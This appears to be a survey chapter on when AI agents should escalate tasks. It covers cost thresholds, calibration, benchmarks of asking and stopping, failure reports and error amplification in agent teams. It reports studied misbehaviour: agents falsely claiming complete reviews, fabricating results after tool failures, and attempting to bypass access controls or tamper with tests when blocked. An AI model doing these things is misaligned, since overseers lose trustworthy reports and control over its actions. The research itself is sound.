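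The cost of asking also depends on how busy the superior is. Wang and Rachev (2026), in *Operating Imperfect AI*, model an automated system that passes cases to a fixed team of human experts. Each new case delays those behind it, so its cost includes that delay and the expert's fee. They prove that the system should keep riskier cases as the backlog grows, and send more cases to the experts when it becomes less reliable. If a queue adds 200 euros to the cost of asking, the worker's threshold falls from 0.75 to 0.55. When cases arrive fast enough and the system is unreliable enough, no threshold can meet the safety standard and keep the queue from growing without limit.

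### Asking before the work is finished

An agent partway through a task has a further reason to hand over early, which is that it avoids paying for the rest of its own work. If each of its *T* steps costs κ and it has completed *t* of them, Shaikh's threshold becomes

*q* − γ/*L* + (*T* − *t*)κ/*L*.

The booking worker's threshold rises from 0.75 to 0.80 when ten steps remain at 5 euros each. The added term shrinks as the number of remaining steps falls to zero.

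This formula compares asking now with finishing regardless of what turns up. The agent can also take one more step and then decide. Suppose the worker's confidence is 0.60, and for 10 euros it can look up the partner airline's ticket rules. Half the time the rules will raise its confidence to 0.95, and half the time they will lower it to 0.25. If the worker looks first, it will go ahead in the good case, at an expected cost of 50 euros, and ask in the bad case, at a cost of 250 euros. The expected total is 10 + 0.5 × 50 + 0.5 × 250 = 160 euros, compared with 250 euros for asking now, so the worker should look first.

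On average, looking doesn't change the worker's confidence, since 0.60 is the midpoint of 0.95 and 0.25. Looking helps because the worker acts differently depending on what it finds. Shaikh's full solution accounts for this by working backwards from the last step. At each earlier step, the agent compares the cost of asking now with the cost of one more step plus the expected cost of the best choice afterwards. Shaikh proves that the best policy still has a single threshold at each step, provided the pieces of evidence are independent of each other given whether the agent will succeed.

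How the thresholds change over time depends on the penalty for each step. In Shaikh's simulation, when the penalty is small, they stay between 0.02 and 0.08 until the final step and then jump to 0.75. Before that step, the agent should therefore keep collecting evidence unless it is almost certain to fail. When the penalty is ten times larger, the threshold starts at about 1, so the agent should hand over immediately.

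Shaikh's model assumes that waiting doesn't reduce the superior's chances. In practice, the seats may sell out, or a confused worker may leave things in a worse state. In *TACIT-Switch*, Lei and Huang (2026) trained a program to decide when a low-cost model should hand an unfinished task to a stronger one for good, using warning signs such as repeated or invalid actions. Handing over when those signs accumulated solved 159 of 274 simulated household tasks, while handing over at a fixed step solved 137 at a similar cost. Handing over a little earlier or later could work just as well.

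Waiting is also pointless if the extra evidence doesn't distinguish good runs from bad ones. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) had models estimate the chance that a coding agent built on the same model would succeed, at 25%, 50% and 75% of the way through its task. Confidence usually fell as the work went on, but by about as much in successful runs as in failed ones, and the two averages stayed within 0.05 of each other. An agent with a fixed confidence threshold would therefore escalate more often late in a task without choosing the right tasks to escalate.

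Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *EmbodiedMonitor*, got a somewhat better result with eight multimodal models acting in simulated homes: the models' forecasts of the final outcome became more accurate during the task. However, the models often reported progress when nothing had changed, and failed to notice when something they had achieved was undone. Both mistakes raised their confidence when it should have stayed level or fallen.

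### Why have more than two levels?

These formulas assume a fixed hierarchy. Garicano (2000), in *Hierarchies and the Organization of Knowledge in Production*, asks what kind of hierarchy would be worth building. Workers in this economic model meet problems ranging from common to rare and produce only when they have a solution. Learning to solve more kinds of problem costs more. A worker alone would learn the most common kinds first and stop when the next kind is too rare to repay the cost of learning it.

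In a team, workers can ask a manager who has learned the rarer problems. Each question takes a fraction *h* of the time a worker spends on a problem, and it takes the manager that long even if the manager doesn't know the answer. If workers can solve a share *F* of problems themselves, then, as Garicano and Rossi-Hansberg (2014) explain in *Knowledge-based Hierarchies*, one manager can support *n* workers as long as

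*n* · *h* · (1 − *F*) ≤ 1.

When *h* = 0.1 and workers solve 80% of problems, one manager can support 50 workers. If the workers learn to solve 90%, the manager can support 100.

Garicano shows that in the best arrangement, workers learn to solve the most common problems and each higher level learns to solve rarer ones, with no overlap. If instead a manager knew how to solve a common problem and the workers knew how to solve a rarer one, swapping that knowledge would leave output and the cost of learning unchanged, but the workers would ask fewer questions.

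The same accounting determines how many levels are worthwhile. Suppose 250 workers solve 80% of their problems, so they need five managers. All five could learn to solve the rest, or they could learn enough to bring the total to 96% and pass the last 4% to a specialist, who would have just enough time to deal with them (250 × 0.1 × 0.04 = 1). The extra level adds one salary, but only one person has to learn the rarest problems instead of five. It is worth adding if training the other four would cost more than the salary. A team of 50 has only one manager, so a specialist would save nothing. More levels therefore make sense in a large organisation with rare problems that are difficult to learn.

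Garicano and Rossi-Hansberg report evidence from US law firms for a related prediction, that more knowledgeable managers lead larger teams. The lesson for language-model agents is less direct, because every worker can be a copy of the same trained model. The nearest equivalent to the cost of training a manager is the extra cost of running a larger model or giving it more material to read. If that cost is low, specialised knowledge justifies few levels, and the remaining levels need some other purpose, such as keeping the person in control of the budget.

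Garicano's workers also always know when they cannot solve a problem. They may not know who has the answer, but they never mistake a wrong solution for a right one. In terms of thresholds, their confidence is always 0 or 1 and always correct.

### Where language models draw the line

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju measured how far eight models from the Qwen, GPT-5, Llama and Mistral families depart from this ideal. None was among the strongest models available by late 2026. Each model predicted a human decision, such as whether a lender had approved a loan or whether readers had called a comment toxic. It then received its own prediction and chose whether to act on it or escalate. The prompt usually stated how accurate a simple rule was in cases of that kind, which let the researchers vary the model's chance of being right and observe how often it escalated.

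A model's implicit threshold is the accuracy at which it escalates half the time. GPT-5-mini's was about 53% and Qwen3.5-9B's about 56%, while GPT-5-nano's was 91% and Llama 4 Maverick's 92%. By the simple formula, GPT-5-mini was acting as if an error were roughly twice as bad as asking, and Llama 4 Maverick as if it were more than twelve times as bad. Llama 3.3 70B and Mixtral 8x7B had fitted thresholds above 100%, which means they tended to escalate even when the stated accuracy was very high. Larger models were not consistently more or less cautious. The models weren't told how bad an error would be, so none of these thresholds is wrong in itself, but an engineer who swaps one model for another could unintentionally change how often a system asks for help.

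To estimate the models' confidence, the researchers removed the accuracy statement and worked out which stated accuracy would have produced the same escalation rate. By this measure, the models overestimated themselves in 201 of 304 combinations of model and condition, or 66%. GPT-5-mini looked well calibrated on average, with an estimated accuracy of 80% and an actual accuracy of 78%, but its estimates ranged from 38 points too low on some loan decisions to 27 points too high on some toxic comments. The method infers a model's beliefs indirectly, from its behavior, and some models' escalation rates varied erratically as the stated accuracy rose.

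The researchers then told the models that an error cost four times as much as escalating, which puts the best threshold at 75%. Prompting helped most in combination with extra reasoning:

| Share of escalation decisions that were correct | Qwen3.5-9B | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| No help | 62.0% | 64.7% |
| Told the cost ratio | 63.9% | 75.8% |
| Given more reasoning | 61.9% | 73.2% |
| Both | 78.8% | 87.1% |

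Fine-tuning Qwen3.5-9B on worked examples gave even better results. The examples showed how to take the accuracy from the prompt, multiply the error rate by the cost ratio and compare the result with the cost of asking. The fine-tuned model made the right choice at least 98% of the time in every test, including film recommendations, which were not in its training data.

Without the accuracy statement, the share of correct decisions dropped to about 84%, and to between 48% and 68% when an error cost four times as much as asking. The model made up an accuracy figure, usually between 75% and 85%, and then did the arithmetic correctly. Training had taught it to apply a threshold but not to estimate its own chance of being right, and in most real tasks nobody can supply that estimate.

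Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, found that models often ignore the stakes when they have to rely on their own confidence. The models could answer a question or abstain. A right answer earned 1 point, abstaining earned nothing and a wrong answer lost λ points, so a model should answer only if its confidence is at least λ/(1 + λ). Raising the penalty from 0.1 to 100 raises that threshold from 0.09 to 0.99, yet the models answered almost as often at the higher penalty.

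When Wang and colleagues used ordinary software to apply the threshold to each model's stated confidence, scores improved. On a set of very hard questions with penalties of 10 or more, GPT-5-nano's average scaled score rose from −0.69 to almost zero, and Gemini 3 Flash's from −0.52 to −0.17. All ten models still scored below zero, the score for never answering. The software applied the threshold correctly, but the models' stated confidence was still too high.

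*Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) presents evidence that internal confidence signals help determine whether a model abstains. This is compatible with Wang and colleagues' results, since a model can act on its confidence and still use the same threshold however serious an error would be.

### What a wrong estimate costs

Shaikh puts a limit on how much poor calibration can cost. Suppose the worker's true chance of success is 0.60 but it estimates 0.80. Its threshold is 0.75, so it goes ahead at an expected cost of 400 euros, when asking would have cost 250. The mistake costs 150 euros, which is *L* times the difference between the threshold and the true chance. If the worker had estimated 0.70, its estimate would still have been wrong, but it would have asked and the error would have cost nothing.

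An estimate does harm only when it falls on the other side of the threshold from the truth. The distance from the truth to the threshold is then never more than the error in the estimate. Averaged over many decisions, this gives

extra cost ≤ *L* × average of |true probability − estimated probability|.

The limit applies to the choice between asking now and finishing, and only if the agent uses the break-even threshold for that choice. A badly chosen threshold adds a further cost.

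To keep this cost low, a worker's confidence estimates must be lower for the tasks it is going to fail, as well as calibrated on average. A worker that succeeds on 78% of its tasks and reports 0.78 every time is perfectly calibrated, but if it asks for help only when its estimate is below 0.75, it will never ask.

Shaikh concludes that improving calibration matters more than improving the decision rule. The bound alone can't establish this, because it only limits how much damage poor calibration can do. In a simulation of 40,000 questions, both calibration and the decision rule affected the results. With accurate confidence estimates, the rule that ignores the value of waiting gave 93.4% correct answers, and the full solution gave 96.0% at a lower cost. When Shaikh made 30% of the junior agent's failures look exactly like successes, accuracy fell from 95.2% to 85.7%. The agent also asked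 for help on 37% of questions instead of 47%, even though it needed more help.

Shaikh also ran a small test on 257 programming tasks, with a 1.5-billion-parameter model as the junior and a 7-billion-parameter model as the senior. Alone, the junior solved 62.3% of the tasks and the senior solved 80.9%. A statistical model estimated the junior's chance of success from the probabilities it assigned to each piece of text as it wrote. The junior handed a task over as soon as this estimate fell below a fixed threshold, on average 29% of the way through the tasks it handed over. The pair solved 74.7% of the tasks and generated slightly less text than the junior would have alone. When the junior instead finished every answer before deciding whether to hand over, the pair reached about the same accuracy but generated 41% more text than the junior alone.

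The test left much of the theory unexamined. It used a single fixed threshold, so it can't show whether the step-by-step thresholds from the full solution work better on real models. It didn't check whether the benefit shrinks as calibration gets worse, which was one of three predictions Shaikh registered in advance. It also covered only one pair of models and one kind of task.

The results show a problem with using a single success rate for the superior. The junior failed 97 tasks, and the senior also failed 43 of them. The senior's success rate was 81% overall but only 56% on the tasks where the junior needed help. If asking cost 600 euros and an error cost 1,000, a junior using the overall rate in the formula would ask whenever its confidence was below 0.21. But even when the junior was certain to fail, asking would prevent only about 560 euros of losses on average, less than the 600 it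 cost, so the junior should never ask.

### A worker that is confidently wrong

If a worker is equally confident in its failures and its successes, no confidence threshold can separate them. In Kaddour and colleagues' tests on 100 programming tasks, models that reviewed finished work greatly overestimated how often it succeeded. Gemini 3 Pro predicted an average success rate of 77% when the true rate was 22%, GPT-5.2-Codex predicted 73% against 35%, and Claude Opus 4.5 predicted 61% against 27%.

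A statistical correction can bring such estimates down to the right average, but it would not help much with Gemini's, which clustered near 100% whether the work was good or bad. The corrected estimate would be about 22% for nearly every task, so the worker would have to escalate nearly all of them. Escalating is safer than acting on false confidence, but the worker would make few decisions itself.

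Better evidence can do more than a statistical correction. When Kaddour and colleagues told the reviewing models to look for bugs before giving a confidence estimate, the share of failed tasks rated 0.7 or higher fell from 72% to 45%. For GPT-5.2-Codex, the instruction lowered confidence about equally on good and bad work, so a statistical correction would have done as well. Gemini and Claude lowered their estimates more for bad work, although the sample was too small to confirm the difference.

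The source of the confidence figure also matters. Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, compared the confidence models stated with the probabilities they assigned to their answers internally. On a measure of how often each signal ranked a right answer above a wrong one, where 0.5 is chance, the internal probabilities scored between 0.62 and 0.80 and the stated confidence between 0.51 and 0.68. Stated confidence better predicted whether a model would later stand by its answer. An orchestrator that asks a worker how sure it is may therefore mostly learn whether the worker is about to go ahead. Many commercial models don't reveal their internal probabilities, so an independent check, such as looking up the booking with the airline, is often the better option.

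### Losses without a price

All the thresholds here require a figure for the loss. Wang and Rachev convert every harm in their model into expected money, but a rough figure is sometimes enough. A worker with a confidence of 0.70, whose superior is right 90% of the time and costs 150 euros to ask, should ask if an error would cost more than 750 euros. If a missed meeting would cost somewhere between 5,000 and 50,000 euros, the worker should ask, and nobody needs a more exact figure.

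As the loss grows without limit, the cost of asking stops mattering and the threshold approaches *q*. The worker should then ask whenever the superior is more likely than the worker to be right. Under the simpler formula, the worker would always ask, because that formula assumes the superior is never wrong.

Other cases do not fit the formula. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju gave six of their models dilemmas about whom a self-driving car should save. The models escalated between 68% and 100% of the time, and the stated accuracy made little difference. The researchers consider this behavior appropriate because such questions have no objectively correct answer, so a probability of being right has no clear meaning.

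The formula also doesn't account for limits that only the person may change, such as the trip's budget. The worker should check whether it is allowed to make a decision before it compares any costs.

### A superior that knows less

Under the formula, an agent should not ask a superior who is unlikely to help. If the trip planner were right about partner-airline tickets only 60% of the time, the worker's threshold would fall to 0.45. Garicano's model suggests that such superiors will be common, because managers in the model learn the exceptions and leave routine knowledge to the workers. A trip planner may know which meetings can move but very little about airline tickets.

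But a worker seldom knows its superior's success rate, and an overconfident worker may well underrate the superior too. If it estimates the trip planner's success rate at 70% when the true rate is 90%, its threshold for deciding alone drops from 0.75 to 0.55, and it will keep many decisions that it should escalate. The superior's success rate also depends on how much information the worker passes on, such as the ticket rules and its reasons for doubt. When a decision needs the superior's authority but the worker has the relevant knowledge, the worker should send a recommendation with it.

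The formula can lead to a bad choice when neither agent is likely to succeed. Suppose the worker has a 10% chance of being right and the trip planner 20%. Going ahead has an expected cost of 900 euros and asking has an expected cost of 150 + 800 = 950, so under the formula the worker goes ahead with tickets that will very likely be refused. This happens because the formula includes only those two options. If the worker could also report that it has found no reliable way to use the old tickets, the trip planner could buy new ones today, perhaps for 300 euros more instead of 1,000.

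## Whether AI agents stop and report when blocked

A trip planner can respond to a failure only if the agent below it recognises that it is blocked, stops, and reports. An agent can have any one of these abilities without the others. Recognising a block means the agent works out from what it has observed that it can't finish the task with the information, tools and permissions it has. Stopping means ending the attempt instead of guessing, retrying or looking for a way round. Reporting means sending a true message with enough information for the next level to act.

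*Finishing the Task Is Not Enough* (Bai, Ding and Taylor, 2026) found that two models usually recognised a problem before they planned to involve people. The models were given simulated healthcare jobs, such as registering patients, and each situation got worse in three rounds. After the first round, the models' assessments identified the current problem in 119 of 120 runs, but only 10 of the 120 action plans involved human support. After the second round, 111 did. Trying alone may have been reasonable while the problems were mild, and the models only proposed actions.

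### Silent failure, false completion and honest partial results

Suppose the transport agent asks for five seats and the booking worker can get only four. The worker could send any of these messages:

- "Five seats booked." This is a false claim of completion.
- "Booking confirmed, reference attached." Nothing here is false, but the worker has left out the missing seat.
- "Four seats booked. The flight has no fifth seat." This is an honest partial result.

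Either of the first two messages makes the failure silent, because the transport agent will believe everyone has a seat. A failure can also be silent because the worker doesn't know about it. In *When Passing Tests Hides Vulnerabilities*, Bai, Waseem and colleagues (2026) examined 1,030 runs of coding agents built on GPT-4o-mini, an old model, and confirmed 170 cases in which the code passed its functional checks but was insecure.

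An agent can report honestly without abandoning the whole task. *AgentAbstain* (2026), a test of whether agents know when not to act, credits agents that finish the safe parts of a task and flag or block the rest.

Agents often misreport incomplete work even when nothing is blocking them. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6, to review sets of files that fitted within each model's memory. They checked the logs to see which files each agent had read, counting a file as read if the agent had seen even one line unique to it. Agents missed at least one file in 774 of 1,140 runs. In 409 of those 774 runs they claimed a complete review, in 213 they didn't mention the gap, and in 152 they admitted it.

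Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed planted defects about 1.8 times as often as agents that had read every file. When Smyth and colleagues required agents to delegate to subagents, the agents covered more files, but most of the remaining incomplete reviews were still misleading.

A clear error message makes an honest report more likely. In *Fabrication After Tool Failure* (2026), agents whose tools had failed made up a value, or a reason for not giving one, in 10–25% of cases. The rate depended almost entirely on whether the tool's response made the failure explicit. Adding one sentence to the prompt that named a failure state cut the rate about tenfold. Even so, *Failure-Transparent Agents* (2026) documents agents making unsupported claims of success after failures they could see.

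Language models are poor at detecting false completion from the record of another agent's run. Advani tested five models as judges of customer-service runs. On a measure where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, none scored above 0.65, even with the full task specification, while a simple classifier based on word frequencies scored 0.83. The judges treated confident closing language as evidence that the job was done.

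### Asking for missing information

Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026), in *HIL-BENCH (Human-in-Loop Benchmark) Do Agents Know When to Ask for Help?*, tested whether agents notice that they lack information and ask for it. They took 150 software repairs and 150 database questions from existing benchmarks and built three to five blockers into each. Of the 1,131 blockers, 42% were missing facts, such as the time limit that defines a "quick pit stop". Another 36% were ambiguous requests, and 22% were contradictions, such as a question about northern California schools that names southern ones.

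The tasks contain blockers that an agent cannot resolve by guessing or searching. A task qualified only if reference models passed it no more than 5% of the time without asking, and at least one model passed it close to 90% of the time when given the information needed to resolve every blocker. Most blockers become apparent only while the agent is working. In database tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 found 61% of the blockers when it could explore the database, but only 11% when it had just the question.

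An agent can put questions to a simulated human, played by a language model with access to the missing answers. It releases an answer only if the question targets a particular blocker. The score combines precision, the share of questions that target a blocker, with recall, the share of blockers that the agent resolves by asking:

Ask-F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

An agent that resolves four of five blockers by asking 50 questions has a recall of 80% but a precision of 8%, so it scores 14.5%. Including precision in the score prevents an agent from doing well by asking about everything.

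In the table, success means that the model solved the task in at least one of three attempts.

| Task and model | Success with all information | Success when it must ask | Recall | Precision | Ask-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Database, GPT-5.3-Codex | 86.0% | 5.3% | 14.0% | 55.3% | 22.3% |
| Database, GPT-5.4 | 86.0% | 17.3% | 22.7% | 54.3% | 32.1% |
| Database, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.7% | 35.3% | 59.2% | 35.6% | 44.5% |
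| Database, Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.7% | 39.3% | 61.2% | 54.3% | 57.5% |
| Software, GPT-5.3-Codex | 67.3% | 2.0% | 23.5% | 56.5% | 33.2% |
| Software, GPT-5.4 | 67.3% | 1.3% | 27.0% | 52.3% | 35.6% |
| Software, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 84.7% | 5.3% | 36.2% | 47.5% | 41.1% |
| Software, Claude Opus 4.6 | 69.1% | 9.4% | 34.6% | 26.3% | 29.9% |

Success falls so far partly because an agent has to resolve every blocker to pass. If it has an independent 61% chance of finding each of four blockers, it finds all four in about 14% of attempts. Over three attempts, its chance of finding all four at least once is about 36%, close to Claude's actual success rate of 39% on database tasks.

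The GPT models rarely detected missing information. When asked to find mentorship badges, for example, GPT-5.4 dropped "mentorship" and searched for any badge. An escalation threshold can't help an agent that doesn't detect the gap, because the agent never reaches the point of deciding whether to escalate. Gemini asked an average of 6.6 questions per database task, but many were too broad or poorly targeted.

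Claude sometimes recognised that it was stuck and submitted an answer anyway. Trinh and colleagues report this behaviour in some of its "alignment" failures on database tasks, in which an agent pursues the wrong goal or makes something up. The share was 45% when Claude had nobody to ask and 40% when it could ask, but each figure comes from only 20 runs.

Later models did better on some tasks. GPT-5.5 solved 32% of the software tasks when it had to ask, compared with 1% for GPT-5.4. Stronger models have since appeared. Training can also help. Trinh and colleagues trained a 32-billion-parameter model with a reward of 0.3 for each useful question, a penalty of 0.1 for each useless one, and a final reward based on the share of blockers it found. After training, the model asked better questions and solved more tasks. Training on database tasks also improved its questions on software tasks, and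 training on software tasks improved its questions on database tasks.

### Stopping at a barrier

Sometimes an agent has all the information it needs, but something in its environment prevents it from finishing. In *Knowing When to Stop*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested eight models in this situation by combining 102 software repairs with 12 kinds of fault, and recorded 19,371 runs of up to 80 steps each. Six of the faults were persistent barriers that needed outside help, such as a source file the agent had no permission to change. Three prevented the agent from testing its work, two cleared after a retry or two, and in the last the bug was already fixed. To succeed across these cases, an agent has to keep trying when a fault is temporary and stop when a barrier is persistent.

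For each persistent barrier, the researchers defined how much evidence an agent needs before it should stop. With a protected file, the agent must have had an edit refused and either seen that the file belongs to the system administrator or tried to change the permissions and been refused. With a lost connection, it needs three failures in a row, because the temporary version of that fault clears after two. Ordinary software applied these rules to the output of the agent's tools, so the results show that the agent had the evidence, but not that it understood it.

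When agents faced persistent barriers, they collected enough evidence in 98.6% of runs, usually within the first ten steps, but they still used all 80 steps in 33.5% of runs. In 51.1%, they ended by marking their work as unverified, which was the honest option available. After collecting enough evidence, they made an average of 39 more tool calls, which in a few runs included attempts to bypass access controls or tamper with tests.

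The researchers then added a tool for escalating to a human, with instructions on when to use it. In pairs of runs where the agent collected enough evidence both with and without the tool, the share that ran out of steps fell from 34.0% to 6.7%, and the average number of further calls fell from 38.9 to 17.5. Since agents could already end honestly without the tool, it probably helped by presenting a handoff as an acceptable way to finish.

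The effect varied between models. The tool cut the share of runs in which Kimi K2.5 ran out of steps from 87% to about 14%. Qwen3-Coder 30B escalated in only 20% of runs. The tool also caused some unnecessary handoffs. In 10 of 816 runs with a temporary connection fault, the agent escalated without repairing anything, although the connection would have recovered.

For the Qwen model, which rarely escalated, Chen and colleagues tested a monitor that collects related errors, reminds the agent of them and offers a partly completed report. On a new set of tasks, the monitor raised the share of runs with an escalation from 16.3% to 42.5%. A script then removed the barrier whenever the agent escalated, and the share of tasks eventually solved rose from 7.6% to 21.8%.

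Another language model, GPT-5.6 Terra, rated 3,149 of the handoff reports from persistent barriers. It judged 74.1% sufficient for the recipient to act on, 25.9% partial, meaning that the recipient would need important clarification, and none insufficient. Nearly all the reports fully described the barrier, the help needed and the condition for resuming work. But 35.7% described the agent's own progress incompletely, including 97.3% of the partial reports. The report form had fields for the barrier, the evidence, the attempts and the request, but none for progress, so adding one might be an easy improvement.

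Models that escalated often did not necessarily write good reports. Kimi escalated in 82% of runs, but only 53% of its reports were rated sufficient, compared with 87% for Qwen3-Coder 30B, which rarely escalated. The rating model was given only the task and the report, so its ratings measure how much information a report contained, not whether it was true. Nobody checked the ratings against human judgments, and the rating model gave its highest ratings to reports that the same model had written, although it wasn't told which model wrote each report.

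### False reports that something is missing

An agent that escalates can also give a false account of what is blocking it. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (Shekkizhar, Jwalapuram et al., 2026) examines more than 2,500 runs in which agents had private files and could reach each other only by message. In one legal task, the lead agent listed an expert report and a sales spreadsheet as "not provided". Two other agents had these files, but the lead had not contacted either of them. In a customer-records task, the coordinator blamed the marketing agent for not issuing a record that the coordinator had never asked for.

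The lead in the legal task knew only that the files weren't in its folder. If it had reported that, a higher level could have told it whom to ask. A reader who believes the files were "not provided" may ask the client for them or decide to do without them. Scores for the finished work may not reveal the mistake. Three legal documents with this error scored between 0.74 and 0.91 out of 1.

Agents can also be wrong about their own abilities. When its browser tool was blocked, one agent reported that it had no web access without trying the command line, which worked for another agent on the same kind of task. Shekkizhar and colleagues found no run in which an agent went back to a source to check another agent's factual claim, so a mistaken report of "no access" can go unchallenged. Agents mostly contacted others when their instructions listed what those others held, so an orchestrator could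 prevent some of these errors by including that information. The study doesn't estimate how often these failures happen.

Sometimes a report is missing because the orchestrator finishes without it. *ArcticSwarm* (2026) describes a web research test in which 12.6% of 9,016 delegated subtasks had returned no result when the orchestrator gave its final answer. Most of these had ended in an error or were still running. The answer was right in 81.6% of cases with no failed or unfinished subtask, and in 64.1% of cases with at least one failed subtask. Harder questions may explain part of the difference. An orchestrator should still treat a subtask that has not replied differently from one that found nothing.

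### What a failure report must contain

Judging by the HTN repair programs, a failure report should contain the information a program needs before it can repair a plan.

| Item | Why a repair program needs it |
|---|---|
| Current state | IPyHOPPER and SHOPFixer look for a repair that works from here |
| Actions already taken | Rewrite builds its new plan around them, and they may have left payments or refunds due |
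| Condition that failed | SHOPFixer uses it to find the earliest task that depended on it |
| Options tried, and why each failed | The program can avoid repeating them, or return to one if a limit changes |
| What remains valid | The program can keep these parts of the plan |
| Whether the search proved the task impossible or just stopped | More time may help only if the search was unfinished |

If an agent reports only the failure, the recipient could discard good work. *Dittany* notes that a failed run can contain results that are still useful alongside a chain of affected steps.

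A separate agent also needs to know where each claim came from, and it needs a specific request with any deadline. The ratings in the study by Chen and colleagues covered the request but not whether the agent had finished looking for alternatives. A report could therefore be rated sufficient without telling the recipient whether more searching might help.

Software can fill in some of these items, such as the purchases made and the errors received, from its own records, so the report depends less on the agent's account. In the experiment with the monitor, Chen and colleagues also applied a stricter test, requiring good grounds for escalating and a complete, accurate report. The number of runs that passed rose from 0 to 108 out of 510.

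### Two reports for Lisbon case B

In case B, the only remaining flight lands two hours after the meeting is due to start. Suppose today is Monday, the group was due to fly on Wednesday, and the meeting is on Thursday. A bad report from the transport agent might read:

```
The airline cancelled the flight to Lisbon. No alternative is available.
I could not complete the travel task.
```

A good report might read:

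```
Failed condition   Five valid seats on a flight that arrives before the
                   09:00 meeting on Thursday.
Current state      All five travellers are at home. The airline's site
                   shows our booking as cancelled (checked at 14:05).
Actions taken      Booked five seats for Wednesday. Requested a refund of
                   1,400 euros, which has not arrived.
Options tried      All flights on Wednesday and Thursday. Only one has
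                   five seats. It lands at 11:00 on Thursday and costs
                   1,500 euros, which is within my budget.
Still valid        The travellers' details and the other travel limits.
                   I have not checked the hotel or the meeting.
Search status      Flights: finished, and none arrives in time.
                   Trains: not searched.
Request            Can the meeting start at 12:30 or later? The airline
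                   is holding the seats until 18:00 today.
```

With the bad report, the trip planner can tell the transport agent to search again, ask the person for more money, or cancel the trip. Another flight search would find nothing new, the budget isn't the problem, and the trip is still possible on the late flight, which the report doesn't mention.

With the good report, the trip planner can have the meeting agent ask the client about a 12:30 start. It can also tell the lodging agent not to pay for Wednesday night, which the group wouldn't need if it flew on Thursday. If the client agrees before 18:00, the transport agent can book the seats. If the client refuses, the trip planner knows from the report that nobody has looked at trains, and can ask for that search before telling the person that the group can't get there in time.

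## Error amplification across levels

A failure can be escalated only if the agent, or a program watching it, has detected the failure. An undetected error is passed up the hierarchy as a success, and other agents build on it. Error amplification therefore comes mostly from failures that nobody has escalated.

Suppose the five travellers live in Madrid, where clocks are an hour ahead of Lisbon. After the cancellation, the booking worker finds a flight on the morning of the meeting that lands at 09:15. Airlines list arrivals in local time, but the worker takes 09:15 to be Madrid time, subtracts an hour, and reports "Five seats booked, landing at 08:15 Lisbon time." The transport agent marks the subtask done. The lodging agent cancels the rooms for the night before, the meeting agent confirms 09:00 with the client and orders a car for 08:30, and the trip planner puts everything into an itinerary.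 No action has failed and the itinerary is consistent, but the group will land a quarter of an hour after the meeting starts. The damage footprint covers most of the trip, but nobody can trace it without knowing that the booking is wrong.

### Four measures of amplification

Researchers measure amplification in at least four ways, which give very different answers for this trip:

| Measure | Definition | Lisbon example |
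|---|---|---|
| Error relative to a single agent | The team's failure rate divided by the failure rate of one agent working alone | Needs many trips; 12 failures in 100 for the team and 10 in 100 for a lone agent would give 1.2 |
| Adoption | The share of agents that repeat the error or rely on it | All five agents |
| Spread | The number of later stages with a wrong result | Four, counting each later agent as a stage |
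| Change in error score per step | The size of the error in an agent's output compared with its size in the agent's input | 1.0, because the arrival time stays 60 minutes wrong |

Adoption has reached every agent on the team, but the error score has not grown. Neither measure captures the consequences, which grew from one wrong number to a cancelled hotel and a missed start. Adoption is also a weak predictor of the final result, because the whole team can repeat an error that turns out not to matter, and one agent's error can ruin the job if that agent writes the final answer.

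*Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (2026) derives an upper limit on a team's error rate relative to a single agent's. Suppose *n* agents each handle a separate subtask, each makes an error with probability *p*, and the job fails if any error survives. The team then fails with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which is never more than *np*. A single agent fails with probability *p*, so the team is at most *n* times as likely to fail. With three agents and *p* = 0.1, the team fails 27.1% of the time, or 2.7 times as often as a single agent.

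If an orchestrator catches each error with probability *d*, the limit falls to *n*(1 − *d*) by the same arithmetic. An orchestrator that catches three errors in four would lower the example's failure rate to 7.3% and its ratio to 0.73. The comparison puts teams at a disadvantage because the team has three subtasks to get right and the single agent has only one. A single agent doing all three subtasks would fail as often as the unchecked team.

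### The agent-scaling study

The most widely quoted amplification figures come from *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025). They kept the prompts, tools and computing budget the same and varied the model and how the agents were organised. They tested nine models: GPT-5 and its mini and nano versions, Gemini 2.0 Flash, 2.5 Flash and 2.5 Pro, and Claude Sonnet 3.7, 4 and 4.5. Much stronger models have since appeared.

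The study compared a single agent with four kinds of team, usually with three workers. Independent agents work without communicating, and a final step combines their results. Decentralised agents debate with each other. In a centralised team, an orchestrator delegates the work and reviews the results. A hybrid team adds some direct contact between workers. The failure ratios in the table are calculated from the shares of tasks completed.

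| | Single agent | Independent | Decentralised | Centralised | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trace-level error amplification | 1.0 | 17.2 | 7.8 | 4.4 | 5.1 |
| Tasks completed | 46.6% | 37.0% | 47.7% | 46.3% | 45.2% |
| Failures relative to a single agent | 1.00 | 1.18 | 0.98 | 1.01 | 1.03 |
| Average reasoning turns | 7.2 | 11.4 | 26.1 | 27.7 | 44.3 |

An early version of the study covered 180 configurations on four sets of tasks: web research, financial analysis, office work and a planning game. It defined amplification as the team's error rate divided by the single agent's, and reported the same values of 17.2 for independent agents and 4.4 for centralised teams. Those values can't be ratios of failure rates. The single agent failed 53% of its tasks, so even a team that failed every task would score 1.9.

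The later version covers 260 configurations and adds software repairs and command-line tasks. It keeps the factors but calls them "trace-level", meaning that they come from an analysis of the text the agents produced while working. The 17.2 therefore describes how errors spread through that text. The later version defines the ratio of failure rates as a separate measure, and by that measure independent agents failed about 1.2 times as often as a single agent. In a January 2026 post for Google Research, also titled *Towards a science of scaling agent systems*, Kim and Liu (2026) explained the factor of 17.2 as the rate at which one agent's mistake reaches the final result, which a reader could easily take to mean 17 times as many wrong answers.

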